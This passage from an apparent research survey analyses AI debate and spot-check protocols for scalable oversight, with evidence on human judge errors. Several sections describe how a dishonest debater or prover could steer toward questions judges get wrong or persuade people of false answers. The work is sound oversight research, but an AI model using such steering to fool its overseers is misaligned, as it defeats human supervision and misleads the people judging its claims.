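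There is little evidence yet on how either works in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with one to eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages, with larger models as judges. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their models were small and their trees shallow, and they didn't test hidden flaws specifically. The result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

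Both protocols also accept the judge's answer at the leaf as the truth. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable and those with a positive tone as probable. Since Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which to pursue, she could make the judge's probabilities contradict each other. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that such a bias can make the full computation unsafe even without debate, but that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

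## Protocols for a small share of errors in unknown places

A developer who can't remove the judge's systematic errors may still be able to limit the damage they do. In May 2025, Irving proposed starting with a computation that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or only random ones. The developer would then change the protocol so that the verdict stays safe under the weaker assumption that η, the share of questions from some distribution μ that the judge gets wrong, is at most ε. Nobody has to know which questions those are. Irving hopes that developers can deal with any errors they do know about by other means.

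### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In Irving's protocol, Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob first chooses a set of questions to reject. He may choose any set that a question drawn from μ falls into with probability at most ε. If a question in the set later goes to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose the statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 papers support it, μ gives the 99 questions equal weight, and ε is 10%, so Bob can reject nine of them. If the judge would answer "yes" for 66 papers, Bob can reduce this to 57, and Alice still has a majority. If the judge would answer "yes" for 55, Bob can reduce this to 46, and Alice loses even if all 55 answers were right. Under the club's rule that every part must be correct, a single rejected leaf defeats Alice, so she can win only if every leaf weighs more than ε.

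The rule works because the judge's real errors are a set that Bob may reject. Suppose Alice's claim is false. If Bob rejected exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and corrected the answers, the debate would proceed as if the judge were infallible, and Alice would lose. Bob can win without knowing where the real errors are, because he can use any permitted set that defeats Alice's argument, and the real errors are one such set. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can therefore win exactly when she has an argument that survives every permitted set of errors.

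With this protection, Alice can lose even when her claim is true, if her argument is fragile. Her defeat therefore doesn't show that the claim is false. To get an answer either way, the developer has to hold a second debate in which she defends the opposite claim. If she loses both, the question remains undecided.

Real debaters have limited computing power, so they can consider only sets of questions that have a short description, such as "all questions about dates written in figures". Irving suspects, without confidence, that the rule would still guarantee something meaningful. He planned to see whether the rule could be combined with forthcoming work on recursive debate, probably the prover-estimator protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a month later.

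### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob has to choose his set before the debate begins. Otherwise he could wait until the debate reached a leaf and then reject only the question there, which would almost always be a tiny share of μ. But he can't write the set down. If questions can be 100 bits long, he would have to mark each of about 10³⁰ possible questions as accepted or rejected.

Irving's solution is based on cross-examination, in which a debater answers questions through separate copies of itself. The solution assumes that the developer knows μ and can draw questions from it.

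1. The debaters receive the question under debate.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob in his current state. Irving calls this copy Cliff.
3. The developer draws questions from μ and asks Cliff which of them he would reject, to check that the share is no more than ε.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Before a question goes to the judge, Cliff says whether he rejects it. If he does, Bob sets the answer.

Cliff returns to his saved state after each question, so he can't adapt to the course of the debate. His choices are like a fixed list that nobody has had to write out. Alice and Bob both act after that state was saved, so they can take his choices into account.

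The third step needs no human answers, because it tests Cliff, not the judge. With ε = 1% and 10,000 sampled questions, a Cliff who uses his full allowance will reject about 100, give or take 10, while one who rejects 2% of all questions will reject about 200. The developer can easily tell the difference.

The unsolved problem is that Cliff must decide which questions to reject before Alice has broken anything down, so he has to anticipate every breakdown she might offer. Irving suggests building Cliff step by step as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how. If we gave each half-year in the club's debate its own Cliff and half of the allowance, the same question could come up in both halves. For example, whether 03/07 means 7 March or 3 July matters to the accounts for January to March and to those for July to September. One Cliff might reject this question while the other accepts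 it. If both reject it, it uses up part of the allowance twice, although it counts only once towards μ.

Experiments with human debaters can't fully imitate Cliff either, because nobody can save a person's mental state and return to it. UK AISI notes this limit for cross-examination in general.

### Which questions count

The rule has no definite meaning until someone chooses μ. Irving distinguishes a *natural* distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the *induced* distribution of questions that trained debaters produce at the leaves.

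Suppose the natural distribution consists of a million equally common questions, and the judge is wrong on 10,000 of them, an error share of 1%. If debaters learn to steer every debate to one of those 10,000 questions, the error share under the induced distribution is 100%.

The effect of steering depends on how far the two distributions differ. If no question is more than c times as common at the leaves as it is naturally, the judge's error share at the leaves is at most c times the natural error share. With c = 5, an error share of 1% can grow to 5%. For a judge with a 1% natural error share to be wrong every time, the debaters have to ask the bad questions 100 times as often as they occur naturally. A developer can always find the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, but may not know the natural distribution well enough to compare them.

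Bob's rule can cope with steering if his allowance and the judge's error share refer to the same distribution. If both refer to the natural distribution, he can reject all 10,000 bad questions, and Alice gains nothing by steering towards them. But if people have measured the judge's errors on natural questions and Bob's allowance covers 1% of the questions at the leaves, the rule can fail, because he can reject only one leaf in a hundred while the judge may be wrong on all of them.

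Using the natural distribution for both has a drawback for an honest Alice. Questions that people never normally ask have no weight, so Bob can reject all of them without penalty. An argument about a new scientific result or an unfamiliar piece of software may consist almost entirely of such questions.

Under the induced distribution, Alice's questions do have weight. But the judge must be right on nearly all questions selected by debaters who were trained to win, which is a much stronger assumption. Developers can test it only after training, and must retest it whenever further training changes what the debaters ask.

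Even when the average error is low, the errors could all be on one important topic, as in prover-estimator debate. Irving mentions that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly) for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

### Two objections

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions a judge would answer in a debate have no known right answers to compare with.

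Irving gave two replies. The first was that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers, for example when a team of experts has more time. If the developer also knows μ, which Irving conceded is hard, comparing the judge with such a team gives some information about ε. If the team agrees with the judge on 299 questions drawn at random from μ, the developer can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of all questions. But this test can't detect errors the team shares with the judge.

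His second reply was that the developer could raise ε until debates stopped making progress on some useful task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving said that this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to have to set many safety parameters this way. This method makes the debate as cautious as it can be while remaining useful, but it does not show that the judge's error share is below ε, so the guarantee may not apply.

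Dai's second objection was that Alice might be able to prove almost nothing. He replaced the judge with a halting oracle, an imaginary black box that always correctly reports whether a given program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a program T stops, and μ gives all programs equal weight. Only a tiny share of programs have anything to do with T, so Bob can reject every answer that might help Alice. She then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle, even though the oracle is never wrong.

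The same problem arises with the 99 papers if μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%. Bob can then reject 10,000 questions, including all 99 about the papers. Even if every paper supported the assumption, Alice would need more than 20,000 papers to guarantee her majority.

Dai asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the question. In Irving's protocol he does, because the developer makes the copy at that point. Making Bob choose one set for all debates would stop him from using his entire allowance on T. But to defeat false claims in many different debates with a single set, he would more or less have to find the judge's real errors, which he doesn't need to do in Irving's protocol.

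Irving's reply addressed the choice of ε but not the halting example. The objection seems decisive for any μ that covers far more questions than a single debate can use. A separate μ for each debate, limited to questions relevant to it, would give Alice a chance. The developer would then have to assume that the judge is reliable on each of these small sets, which is much harder to justify than assuming reliability on a million questions overall.

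### Spot checks without a second debater

Chen and colleagues avoid having to choose μ by counting errors only among the questions that arise in a particular computation. They also do without Bob. A single AI system, the prover, claims that the computation M gives a certain verdict, and a verifier with little computing power checks this claim by asking the judge a few questions.

Suppose M asks the judge the same ℓ questions whatever the judge answers. M is *ε-robust* if changing up to εℓ of the answers in any way never changes the verdict. This is a special case of bounded fractional block sensitivity. The tolerable share of errors depends on the computation, whereas the critical share of lies in the search games depended on the rules and was the same for every large set of objects. If ε is below 1/ℓ, every such M is ε-robust, because the definition doesn't allow even one answer to change.

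Robustness makes spot checks possible because a prover has to falsify many answers to change the verdict. Suppose the prover has written down all the answers and the verdict follows from them. If at most a share ε of the answers differ from the judge's, the verdict is still right. If more than that differ, each randomly chosen answer differs with probability greater than ε, so a moderate number of checks will probably find a mismatch.

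Without robustness, the prover can mislead the verifier with fewer false answers. If every passage of a contract must be correct and one of 1,000 is faulty, the prover has to falsify only one answer, and a verifier who checks 200 passages at random will miss it 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every computation that consults a black box. The reason is similar. If the verdict depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

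Under Irving's rule, a fragile computation may therefore make Alice lose with a true claim. In a single-prover protocol, it may instead let a dishonest prover get a false claim accepted, though an honest prover still passes every check. Anyone who uses spot checks has to establish robustness beforehand, whereas in Irving's debate Bob looks for fragile points.

The verifier must also check that the verdict follows from the answers, ideally without reading all of them. Chen and colleagues do this with an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier exchanges messages with the prover and then reads only a few entries of a list. If the list differs in more than a share ε of its entries from every list that would support the claimed verdict, the verifier almost certainly rejects it. The prover supplies the requested entries, each a question and an answer, and the verifier puts those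 questions to the judge. A second, ordinary interactive proof confirms that M would have asked them.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In most investigations, the next question depends on earlier findings. The club's judge might first decide which month a receipt belongs to and then check that month's total. Chen and colleagues call such questions *adaptive*.

The definition of robustness then has to account for how changed answers affect later questions. An opponent changes some first-level answers, and M works out its second-level questions from the changed answers. The judge answers these new questions, the opponent changes some more answers, and so on. M is ε-robust if the verdict stays the same whenever the opponent makes at most εℓ changes in total. This condition is much stricter, because one change at the start can replace all the later questions.

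Spot checks also become harder. A dishonest prover can show the verifier a question that M would never have asked, along with the judge's correct answer to it. To find out what M would have asked, the verifier needs the earlier answers, which may depend on still earlier ones.

Adding a proof of proximity for each level doesn't solve this by itself. Such a proof shows only that some list close to the true first-level answers leads to the second-level questions. Several lists may be close enough, and each may lead to different questions, so the prover could switch between lists depending on what the verifier checks.

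Chen and colleagues prevent this with *checksums*, short summaries that the prover sends at the start, one for each level. Two different lists that are both close enough to the correct one never have the same checksum, so the prover is committed to at most one such list per level. Each additional level still requires another proof and more questions to the judge.

The table lists their four results. D is the length of the longest chain of gates in the circuit for M, L is the number of levels of questions, and n is the length of the input. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ). The first two rows and the last column leave out constants and smaller factors.

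| Condition | Adaptive questions? | Prover's computing power | Questions to the judge | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M is ε-robust | No | Unlimited | σ/ε | D |
| M is ε-robust | Yes | Unlimited | σL/ε | LD |
| M is ε-robust | Yes | Limited | 2/ε | A constant number |
| The judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial | Yes | Limited | 1 | log n |

The last result needs only one question and no robustness, but it is hard to imagine with a human judge because the verifier evaluates the polynomial at a random point. That point usually lies "between" the real questions and doesn't correspond to anything a person could answer. Chen and colleagues have in mind sources such as databases, which a standard construction can extend to these extra points.

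### Committing to every answer

The protocol in the third row replaces the repeated proofs with cryptography:

1. The prover runs M in full and lists every question with its answer.
2. The prover compresses the list into a short code with a *hash tree* and sends the code to the verifier. The prover can later reveal any entry and prove that it belongs to the code, but can't feasibly do this for two different entries in the same position.
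3. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches the code and leads M to the claimed verdict. A protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 makes this possible without sending the list.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the judge.
5. The verifier accepts the claim if every proof is valid and the judge gives the same answer as the prover each time.

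Adaptive questions are no longer a problem, because the third step confirms that every question on the list follows from the earlier answers, even if some of those answers are false. The only thing left to check is whether the answers are the judge's.

For ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether M asks ten thousand or a billion. If more than 1% of the prover's answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, just under e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%. Chen and colleagues add the tiny chance that the prover breaks the cryptography and round the total chance of accepting a false claim up to one half. Repeating the protocol reduces this chance, as does checking more entries in a single run. About 460 checks are enough to lower the chance of missing the false answers to 1%.

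The prover, however, has to go through all of M, including every answer the judge would give. This rules out trees with 10²⁰ leaves, as it did for the protocols in which Alice writes out the whole computation. Li and colleagues also point out that, unlike in recursive debate, someone has to specify M as an explicit circuit beforehand. The prover therefore can't choose how to break the question down, as Alice can. For many difficult questions, nobody knows the right breakdown in advance.

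### One budget for two kinds of error

The guarantee compares the prover's answers with the judge's. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that Chen and colleagues treat human judgements as correct by definition. If the judge is sometimes wrong, the judge's errors count towards the same tolerance as the prover's false answers.

Chen and colleagues don't derive this result, but it follows from their argument when the questions are non-adaptive. Suppose M would give the right verdict with an infallible judge, and changing up to a share ε of that judge's answers would not alter it. The real judge is persistently wrong on a share η of M's questions. If the prover's answers differ from the real judge's on a share τ, they differ from the infallible judge's on at most η + τ. The verdict is certain to be right only if η + τ is at most ε. The checks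 must therefore catch any prover whose τ exceeds ε − η, which raises the number of checks from 2/ε to 2/(ε − η).

| Judge's error share η | Left for the prover, if ε = 1% | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 250 |
| 0.4% | 0.6% | 334 |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 2,000 |

At η = 1%, the protocol can't tolerate any errors from the prover, so the verifier has to check every answer. Above 1%, even checking every answer can't guarantee the right verdict, because the judge's errors alone may be enough to change it.

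The developer also must know η before choosing the number of checks. To be 95% confident that η is below 0.4%, the developer would need experts to review about 750 of the judge's answers without finding an error. That is more than twice the 334 checks, although one review could be used for many computations of the same kind.

An honest prover has to reproduce the judge's errors here too. A prover who gave the true answer to every question would disagree with this judge on 0.4% of them. Over 334 checks, the verifier would find at least one such disagreement about 74% of the time and reject a true claim.

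This calculation doesn't apply when M's questions depend on earlier answers. By falsifying an early answer, the prover can change which questions M asks later, and the judge's error share on those may be much higher than η. The prover can then again lead M to questions the judge gets wrong, even though M is fixed.

Fresh errors, by contrast, mostly harm honest provers. Zhang and colleagues analyse reviews in which a person checks details of a claim, may make a mistake in any check, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. If the person executes a check correctly with probability at least c, and a correctly executed check lets a false claim pass with probability at most q, then a false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). In the spot checks with ε = 1%, q is 99%. If the judge makes a fresh error on 1% of checks, c is also 99%, and about 202 checks give the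 same protection as 200 without fresh errors.

But each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If every slip makes a correct answer look wrong, an honest prover passes 202 checks only 13% of the time. With one slip in a thousand, it passes 82% of the time. The verifier can avoid most of these false alarms by repeating a question whenever the judge disagrees with the prover.

### Robustness through redundancy

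Many computations aren't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as majority votes, might make them robust, but leave open how to formalize this idea.

Plain voting still requires too many spot checks. Suppose 101 people judge each of the contract's 1,000 passages, giving 101,000 answers, and the majority decides. To hide one faulty passage that everyone would recognise, a prover has to falsify 51 answers. The computation therefore tolerates 50 changes, which makes ε about 0.05% and requires about 4,040 checks. This is far fewer than 101,000, but about four times the 1,000 answers needed to ask one person about each passage. More voters don't help, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number the prover has to falsify. With any number of voters, ε stays below one in 2,000 and the number of checks above 4,000.

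If all 101 voters misjudge one passage, they add 101 wrong answers, or 0.1% of the total, which is already twice the tolerance.

A few spot checks would be enough only if hiding one faulty passage meant changing a fixed share of all the answers, however long the contract is. Error-correcting codes do this for strings of bits by making each bit of the message affect many bits of the encoded version. The equivalent for a contract might be asking whether the number of faulty passages among a certain 500 is even. Answering that requires reading all 500, so such questions would be too large for a human judge.

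UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, calls for theorems, like those for error correction in computing, that would make unstable arguments in ordinary language stable. According to the agenda, most practical computations will contain at least one unstable point. For instance, someone may have to spell out what the original question means before collecting evidence. If they get the meaning wrong, the later answers may all be correct and still support the wrong verdict.

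## Which kind of error human judges make

Each model of error implies a different pattern in people's answers. If errors are fresh, people will often correct a mistake when asked again. If errors are persistent but random, people will repeat their own mistakes, but different people will make different ones. If people err only on close questions, mistakes should disappear once the difference is large. And if an opponent can choose where the errors occur, people should do worse when a persuasive AI argues for the wrong answer.

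### Asking the same person again

A retest puts the same question to the same person twice, with no new information in between. Suppose a judge gives wrong answers 30% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely on every question, the two answers will differ in 2 · 0.3 · 0.7 = 42% of cases. If errors are entirely persistent, so that the judge gets the same 30% of questions wrong each time, the answers will never differ.

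One experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes close to a retest. In it, 127 people chose between two statements about a scientific or technical topic, read a debate between two AIs and chose again. They then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes and chose a third time. Only 13 people changed their answers after the discussion, seven of them from right to wrong. Since 63% were right after the debate, about 59 people would have changed if their third answers had been independent of their second, with the same 63% chance of being right. The experiment probably overstates how persistent the errors are, because people remembered their previous answers and may have wanted to be consistent.

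Court records also suggest that people judge consistently. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a few simple rules, using facts such as pending cases and the defendant's age, determine at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of 21 judges in Harris County, Texas. In a sample of the decisions that looked inexplicable, the apparent noise always had a cause: a mistake in the records, charges from outside the county or details missing from the data. However, the study concerns decisions rather than errors, and judges who follow a rule consistently can repeat the same error.

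There is some evidence of fresh errors too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on court decisions, reports that successive decisions tend to alternate. This suggests that judges occasionally commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a different outcome is due after several similar ones. Such an error could disappear if the same case came up on another day. But it depends on the previous question, so whoever chooses the order of the questions could influence it.

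### Asking someone else

As with the ledger, a vote corrects a persistent error only if most people don't share it. Suppose people are right 70% of the time. If they err independently on every question, a majority of 25 people is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of the questions mislead 90% of people, while only 15% get each of the others wrong. The average error rate is still 30%, since 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.15 = 0.3. But the majority now gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong, so it can't be right more than about 80% of the time, however many people vote.

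| People voting | Independent errors | A fifth of the questions misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 7 | 87% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

A panel of three can hardly distinguish independent errors from errors caused by misleading questions. Comparing two people's answers works better. The two agree 58% of the time when errors are independent and 76% when questions are misleading. Both are wrong 9% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second.

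In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 106 British freelancers to the same 48 questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to check.

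GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants answered 74% correctly without the suggestions and 73% with them. About 16 hours of research per person therefore produced no better results than accepting every answer from GPT-4.

Differences between questions also mattered much more than differences between people. In Recchia and colleagues' statistical model, the odds participants gave to the right answer were 57% lower for a question one standard deviation harder than average, but only 25% lower for a person one standard deviation weaker than average. Shared errors would produce this pattern, and one obvious shared cause is that everyone saw the same AI answers.

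The spread of the scores also suggests that people tended to miss the same questions. If every answer had an independent 74% chance of being right, scores on 48 questions would have a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. In the group without suggestions, it was only about 4 points. Scores bunch together like this when most people get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. For example, if 94% of people were right on the 36 questions that GPT-4 got right, and 15% on the 12 it got wrong, the average would be 74% and the standard deviation 4 points. A majority vote among a large panel of such people would score 75%, the same as GPT-4. Other patterns could also fit, and in the group with suggestions the standard deviation was 6 points, much closer to what independent errors would produce.

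People can also share an error because they share a false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, participants first answered a general question, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, and then judged a more specific claim on the same topic. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half of the participants held the false general belief. In one group, people with the false belief were right about the specific claim only 20% of the time before reading a debate. Random errors at a rate below one half would leave accuracy above 50%, so they can't explain this result.

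To study voting, the researchers afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Where most members had started with the true general belief, the majority was right in 83% of groups, compared with about 70% for individuals with that belief. Where most had started with the false belief, the majority was right in only 42% of groups, slightly below the 44% for individuals. Voting helped only people who were already more likely to be right than wrong. These results show that misleading questions exist but not how common they are, because the researchers chose the topics and balanced the sample.

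Overall, individuals were right 59% of the time after reading a debate, and groups of three were right 62.5% of the time. If errors were independent, the groups would be right about 63% of the time, but this match is weak evidence of independence. With 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, and shared errors would have produced a similar figure in groups this small.

Research on courts shows both shared and personal errors. *Man and machine* lists biases that researchers have found in jurors and professional magistrates, including anchoring (being drawn towards a number mentioned earlier), framing effects and hindsight bias. Experiments on such biases compare groups of people, so they mostly detect errors that push many people in the same direction. But asylum judges differ enormously in their decisions even when cases are assigned at random, and in Harris County a model fitted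 to one judge predicted other judges' decisions much less accurately. A panel can average out these personal differences unless most of its members share the same bias.

### Close questions and confident mistakes

The threshold model, in which judges err only on close questions, matches some of the evidence from AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Nobody knows which proposals are better, so the study compares each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

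Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. When one of them was strongly confident after the discussion, agreement was 68%. When that person's scores also differed by at least two points, it rose to 83%. The 83% figure comes from only 19 comparisons, but agreement was similar, at 79%, in 147 comparisons between proposals on different topics.

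If two people are each independently right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% would therefore mean that each researcher was right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 83% would mean about 91%. If the researchers share errors, they agree more often than this formula predicts, and their true accuracy is lower than these estimates.

Agreement rises with the difference in scores, as the threshold model predicts, but it does not reach 100%. Even on pairs that seemed clear to one researcher, others disagreed about a fifth of the time. This is partly because one person's scores define the gap, so if that person misread a proposal, two close proposals may look far apart. Baig and colleagues found such misreadings in the discussion transcripts, alongside real disagreements about how well a technique would work. Misreadings are probably fresh errors that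 a second look can correct, but the disagreements are more likely to persist.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A leaf in a debate should be much simpler than a research proposal, so researchers might agree more often on leaves even in the same time.

Questions with known answers provide stronger evidence against a strict threshold. In the debates on scientific topics, 61% of the judgements were right. Judges stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28% of the judgements, and 75% of those were right. Confidence is therefore a useful signal, but a judge's feeling that a question is clear doesn't guarantee a low error rate on it.

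### When an AI argues for the wrong answer

An opponent able to place errors freely could make people answer any question wrongly. The experiments so far test a weaker opponent, measuring how often an AI can persuade people of a wrong answer to a question it didn't choose. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

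In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters. The table combines the three experiments in which people read a debate about the claim they had to judge.

| | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate (324 people) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

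In consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer, people were persuaded about as easily in the wrong direction as in the right one. Their accuracy was almost unchanged (51% before and 49% after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. In debate, where the AI has an opponent, far fewer people gave up a right answer than in consultancy, and almost as many corrected a wrong one. Overall accuracy in the debates rose from 48% to 59%. The headline result, an increase from 41% to 58%, comes from the single experiment with the largest gain.

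Recchia and colleagues' participants had no opposing AI either, but they could check GPT-4's answers online. Even when GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose when they saw it and again after they researched it. The research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But many participants treated a failure to find contradicting information as support for the AI's answer. One wrote that, without evidence against the answer, the only possible conclusion was that the AI was right.

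Controversial topics are a harder test because people hold stronger beliefs about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with GPT-4o as the consultant and the debaters. Judges were right 4 to 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy, depending on the topic. On the COVID-19 claims, the advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

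Consultants in that study also used similar methods whether they were right or wrong. With sceptical judges, they cited conflicting evidence in 43% of cases when wrong and 52% when right. They rarely relied on emotional appeals or personal stories. Trusting whichever AI cites evidence would therefore do little to protect a judge from error.

Earlier debate experiments mostly tested judges who lacked information, not judges with false beliefs. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI debaters could read a story that the judges could not. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, describes a similar experiment with human debaters, in which judges were more accurate and better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. Researchers on another project tried debates about code with judges who couldn't program, but dropped the project after two pilots,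 according to *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem*.

None of these results sets an upper limit on the errors an opponent can cause. In the experiments on scientific topics, the researchers assigned the debaters their statements, did not tell them the judges' beliefs and did not train them to win. The debaters therefore could not steer towards questions that people get wrong. The paper notes that its results concern average cases. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, whom it cites, argue that the crucial test is the worst claim a debater can reach.

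How well debaters could steer toward a judge's mistakes depends on how well they can predict them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives early evidence. When GPT-4o judged the same COVID-19 debates as a particular person, it reached the same verdict 68% of the time, and 66% when it was also told the person's background and beliefs. For consultancies, that information raised agreement from 52% to 65%. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o predicted individuals poorly, though current models are much stronger.

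AI judges need separate tests, because their errors differ from people's. In the experiments on scientific topics, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats consultancy only if the AI judge is above a certain level of ability.

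Adding AI judges to a panel may not make it more accurate if the judges share the same errors. When the researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false beliefs about a topic, a vote of seven copies was no more accurate than a vote of three, within the margin of error. Discussion slightly lowered the accuracy of seven copies, from 51% to 48%, but raised it from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from different models with different personas.

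### What averages out and what doesn't

No single model fits all this evidence, but a mixture of models does. One way to describe the mixture is to split judges' tendency to err into four parts and identify which ones a vote removes.

| Source of the error | Example | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| The moment | A misread line in a proposal | Asking the same person again |
| The person | A court judge who is stricter than others | Asking other people |
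| The person and the question together | One person's false belief about one topic | Asking other people |
| The question | An answer that seems right to nearly everyone but is wrong | Nothing, unless the question or the evidence changes |

Fresh errors correspond to the first row, and persistent random errors to the third. Close questions can contribute to every row, since a small influence is enough to change the answer. The last row matters most in a debate because of steering.

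The club's accounts, which have eight leaves, show how much the last row matters. Suppose the accounts are correct and a panel of 25 judges settles whichever leaf the debate reaches. If each judge errs independently on 30% of the leaves, and always on the same ones, the panel will be wrong about at least one of the eight with a probability of about 13%. If a fifth of all leaves are misleading, that probability is about 83%, and if Bob can recognise a misleading leaf, he will win there almost every time without knowing anything about the individual judges. Even if only one leaf in a hundred were misleading, he would find one in about 8% of eight-leaf trees.

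Misleading questions affect the panel like bounded adversarial errors on an unknown share of the questions, so Irving's assumption of a small error share describes a panel better than either model of random errors does. But the experiments give no reason to think the share is as small as 1%, at least for questions as hard as the ones they used. Leaves should be easier, so the share for them could be much lower, but that would have to be measured.

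### Measuring and reducing the errors

*Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology, separates two things that an error rate combines: how well a judge can tell true claims from false ones, and how readily the judge says "yes". The first is called d′ and is calculated as

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a d′ of about 1. So does a stricter judge who accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. The strict judge is harder for a dishonest Alice to fool, but gives Bob more leaves where he can defeat a true claim. Asking judges to be stricter only exchanges one error for the other, whereas better evidence can raise d′.

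But an average d′ can hide misleading questions. In the example where a fifth of the questions are misleading, people accept 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones overall, which gives a d′ of 1.05. On the misleading questions alone, they accept 10% of true claims and 90% of false ones, which gives a d′ of −2.6. Anyone who measures judges this way therefore has to calculate d′ separately for each group of similar questions.

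Such measurements require known answers, which usually come from experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to *Confirmation Bias*, provides five datasets of correct and flawed solutions with expert notes on the errors. Researchers can use these datasets to check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the actual flaw. In some of the programming examples, for instance, the program is faulty, but an accompanying argument places the fault in the wrong part. A judge who accepts that argument reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason, and similar reasoning may lead to a wrong verdict in another case.

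Expert answers are uncertain too. The experts who checked the datasets marked only 222 of 319 medical questions and 120 of 192 Lojban questions as reliable. Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference, and still estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs. With expert answers this uncertain, nobody could confirm that a judge's error share is below 1%.

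UK AISI's research agenda on cognitive science proposes several ways to reduce judges' errors, and there are early results for some of them:

- **Weighting votes by confidence.** In the experiments on scientific topics, this raised the accuracy of three-person groups from 62.5% to 65.3%, which amounts to two more correct groups out of 72.
- **Discussion.** In the same experiments, accuracy stayed at about 62% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among the AI safety researchers, discussion didn't increase agreement overall (53% before and 49% after). It seems to have helped only where they were strongly confident, with agreement rising from 59% to 68%.
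- **Help from an AI.** GPT-4's suggestions on what to check didn't improve accuracy in Recchia and colleagues' study. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Using more qualified judges is another option. In Recchia and colleagues' study, neither medical nor legal experience had a significant effect on the results. This was a weak test, because it measured the effect across all 48 questions, and medical experience can hardly help with contract law or Lojban. UK AISI also asks whether judges can learn how much time to spend on each question, since they should answer both very easy and very hard ones quickly.

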